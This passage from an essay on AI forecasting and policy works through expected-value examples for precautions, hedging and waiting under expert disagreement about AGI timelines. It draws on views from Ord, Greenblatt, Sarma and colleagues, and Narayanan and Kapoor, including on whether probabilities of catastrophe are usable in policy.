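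An outsider can also work out how much settling the argument would be worth to her. If she trusts the three experts equally, her average forecast is about 27%, and buying the precaution for 10 has an expected gain of 16.7. If she could find out which expert had judged the evidence correctly, she would refuse the precaution only if it was the one who forecast 5%. With that knowledge, her expected gain would be (40 + 15 + 0) / 3, or 18.3. Settling the dispute is therefore worth only 1.7 to her, much less than the precaution.

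The saving of 100 is also a forecast, and experts may disagree about it more than they do about dates. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because a 20% chance of an event doesn't show whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters how likely the event would be under different policies.

### Acting before the experts agree

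Hedging means accepting a small loss in some futures to avoid a large one in others. If the outsider is deciding whether to sign a twenty-year office lease for a translation firm, she could pay a higher rent for the right to leave after five years. She will have wasted the extra rent if the firm still needs the office in 2046.

In his Forethought essay, Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to hedge against AI coming early, when they'd be least prepared. That means giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. He worries that a minister who hears the experts' wide range of dates will pick a convenient one. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider it credible that there will be no eruption.

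Other measures are useful no matter when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments set up forums for international coordination, track what AI systems can do, and hire people who can evaluate them. By contrast, strict safety rules in the near term make most sense if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense only if it isn't. The measures that are useful in every case are a good place to start, but Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of them wouldn't be ready in time if the shortest forecasts proved right.

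A government can also prepare a plan now and agree on what evidence would trigger it. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, rethinking long timelines if AI automates more than half of AI research. They would match the evidence to the policy. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet, so security measures should respond to demonstrated abilities. Help for workers can respond to job losses and falling wages. But lawmakers need years to fund better unemployment insurance and build retraining programmes, so they have to start before the losses appear.

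Sarma and colleagues warn against treating triggers as automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single result changed policy much. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, and people argue about its significance once AI crosses it. The researchers would rather use such indicators to guide regular reviews. That seems too weak, because anyone who dislikes the plan can use the review to explain the evidence away. It might be better for the plan to go ahead unless reviewers find a good reason to stop it.

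### When is it worth waiting?

There is a 37.5% chance that the report the outsider is waiting for will appear by the end of 2027 and raise her forecast of AGI by 2030 from 25% to 40%. If it doesn't appear by then, her forecast will fall to 16%.

Suppose she can buy a precaution that costs 20 and saves 100 if AGI arrives by 2030. Buying it now has an expected gain of 25 − 20 = 5. If she waits, she will buy it only if her forecast rises to 40%:

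expected gain from waiting = 37.5% × (40 − 20) + 62.5% × 0 = 7.5

Waiting is better by 2.5, because it will probably save her from buying a precaution that isn't worth its price. But this assumes the precaution will work as well a year from now. If the delay reduces what it can save from 100 to 80, the expected gain from waiting falls to 37.5% × (32 − 20) = 4.5, and buying now is better. The two choices are equally good when the delayed precaution can save about 83.

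If the precaution cost only 10, she would have no reason to wait for the report, even if the delay did no harm, because she would buy the precaution at either 40% or 16%. Waiting makes sense only if evidence that could reverse her decision is likely to arrive soon, and if that evidence might save her more than she would lose through the delay.

Waiting for the experts to agree usually fails this test. If the uncertainty lasts until AI is already transforming the world, as Ord expects, there will only be time for knee-jerk responses. A government that waits until then has in effect chosen one of the bluntest and least effective policies. This is a strong argument against waiting for certainty, but it applies only weakly to waiting a few months for a particular report.

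Governments can also pay for research instead of waiting for evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers should make reducing uncertainty a main goal. Governments can also take many precautions in stages. A ministry could draft a law and train inspectors this year, then decide whether to enforce the law when more is known.

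### What acting too early costs

If AGI arrives and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, governments may rush out bad rules, and people may lose their jobs with little support. These failures, and the people responsible for them, will be easy to identify. The harm from acting too early is harder to see because it is spread over many people and years.

Sarma and colleagues give several examples of how acting too early could do harm. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than start-ups can, so premature regulation may protect the companies it was meant to restrain. Limits on openly released models could concentrate power in a few laboratories. Badly written rules could also stop people from using today's AI for defence, such as protecting computer networks. Nobody can count the discoveries that researchers would have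 made if the rules hadn't discouraged them. Money spent preparing for AGI also can't be spent on problems people already have.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in the Knight essay, where they say they think drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They favour resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* suggests that governments have been slow to invest in resilience because it depends on ordinary policymaking, which is sluggish in Washington, and because intervening in a few AI companies is easier to justify than intervening in society at large.

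Early warnings can also reduce trust. Ord fears that if many years pass without dramatic change, the public will dismiss people who worry about AI, leaving them with less influence when it matters. Individuals face similar risks. By the outsider's forecast, a student who gives up her degree because she expects AGI by 2030 has a three in four chance of being wrong about the date.

All of these costs belong in the threshold calculation. If a precaution seems to cost 10 but hidden costs bring the total to 30, it is worth taking only at probabilities above 30%. The expert at 25%, who supported it before, should now oppose it. Pointing out that being late would be worse than being early isn't enough, because, as Sarma and colleagues note, that argument can justify almost any amount of precaution.

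### Planning for five years or for twenty

People working on AI safety have to decide which dates to prepare for. Ord thinks they should put some of their effort into projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to write it, publish it and find readers. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once thought there wasn't time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

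Slow projects can also grow. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate more to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time once they allow for AI arriving early.

He also advises against relying too much on present conditions. By 2035 different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want. A plan that depends on knowing the right people at today's laboratories could be useless by then.

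In a reply under Ord's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He argues that effort has more leverage there, meaning that the same work does more good. Fewer people are working on the problem now, the danger is greater if AI comes soon, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. He also gives early dates more weight than Ord does, with perhaps a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. (That milestone would probably come before Ord's.)

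Disagreement among experts can change which project people should choose. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives within five years, and another helps only if it arrives later. If the chance of an early arrival is 20%, the first project is better only if it would do more than four times as much good in its scenario as the second would in its own. If the chance is 50%, the first project only has to do more good than the second.

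Greenblatt also thinks that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes early. Suppose the first project would still do half as much good as the second if AI came late. With a 20% chance of early AI, the first project would then be as worthwhile as the second if it did twice as much good in the early case as the second did in the late case, instead of four times as much. So Greenblatt could be right to focus on early dates even if Ord's probabilities are better. But work aimed at early dates can do harm if AI comes late. Another reader pointed out that companies such as Anthropic have used the prospect of AI arriving soon to justify building it faster.

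Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, argues that which timelines to plan for depends on the problem and on what a person can contribute. For preventing AI from taking over, it favours planning for timelines of two to ten years. It suggests that researchers who already know the subject should focus on the earlier part of that range, because they can start at once, and that funders should focus on the later part, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For improving the future in other ways, such as preventing a few people from seizing power, it favours timelines of more than ten years.

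Part of the calculation is an estimate that the future would be 30 to 50% more valuable if AI automates AI research by 2035 rather than by 2027, assuming people avoid a takeover in both cases. Nobody can check this estimate. The practical advice is more convincing, and it suggests that Ord and Greenblatt may both be right, but about different people. Ord thinks the world as a whole is doing too little about early dates, and that people who already work on AI risk may be doing too little about late ones.

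### Should governments use probabilities of catastrophe?

All these calculations need a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that nobody has a probability of human extinction that a government should use. An insurer can justify a driver's premium with records of past accidents. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid using physics and thousands of smaller impacts. Extinction caused by AI has no such reference class and no reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a chance too close to zero to see on the published chart.

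Narayanan and Kapoor don't think track records can show whom to trust, because overestimating rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different questions, it would take around a trillion forecasts for their Brier scores to reliably show who is better.

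The problem is less hopeless than that number suggests. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because there would be only about a 5% chance of that result if they were right. So a few hundred forecasts of rare events can reveal a large exaggeration. But nobody has hundreds of resolved forecasts about anything like AI causing extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for that case.

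Their other objection is that it isn't legitimate for a government to restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If it wants to stop companies from releasing open models, for example, it has to justify the restriction to the people it will harm, and it can't do that by citing a survey average. They also point out that if the possible loss is billions of lives, even a 1% risk seems to justify extreme measures.

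Governments have to rely on a probability, even if they never state one. A government that refuses a precaution that costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 1,000 if disaster struck is acting as though the risk is below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but a government also needs to know whether those policies would be enough if the risk is high. Some of their own proposals depend on how high it is. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), some of the measures they favour would help whatever happens with AI, but others assume people will stay in control of it.

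This reply shows that governments need to make a judgement, but it doesn't improve the available numbers. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, combining the two groups' forecasts of catastrophe gave about 10% or 1.7%, depending on the pooling rule. If a precaution is justified whenever the risk is above 0.1%, it is worth taking under either figure, and the government doesn't need to know which is better. If a restriction is justified only when the risk is above 5%, the decision depends on the choice of pooling rule, which would be very hard to defend to the people affected.

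The objection is much weaker for timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them. Their main complaint is about definitions. In 2024 they agreed with a Metaculus forecast of a 96% chance that AI would match people on certain graduate exams before 2040, but said exam results couldn't even predict whether AI would replace workers.

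Sarma and colleagues try to avoid the argument over exact probabilities by using forecasts to build scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues would likewise have government agencies plan for AGI arriving soon, along with other plausible futures that would have serious consequences and for which preparation is inadequate. This is good advice for a government that has no plan, because planning can begin before the experts agree.

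Planners who use scenarios still need probabilities. An alien invasion would have serious consequences, and no government is prepared for one. Planners leave it out only because they consider it so unlikely. Calling a scenario "plausible" therefore means judging its probability to be above some unstated threshold. And when planners divide a budget between two plausible scenarios, they have to decide how much more likely one is than the other.
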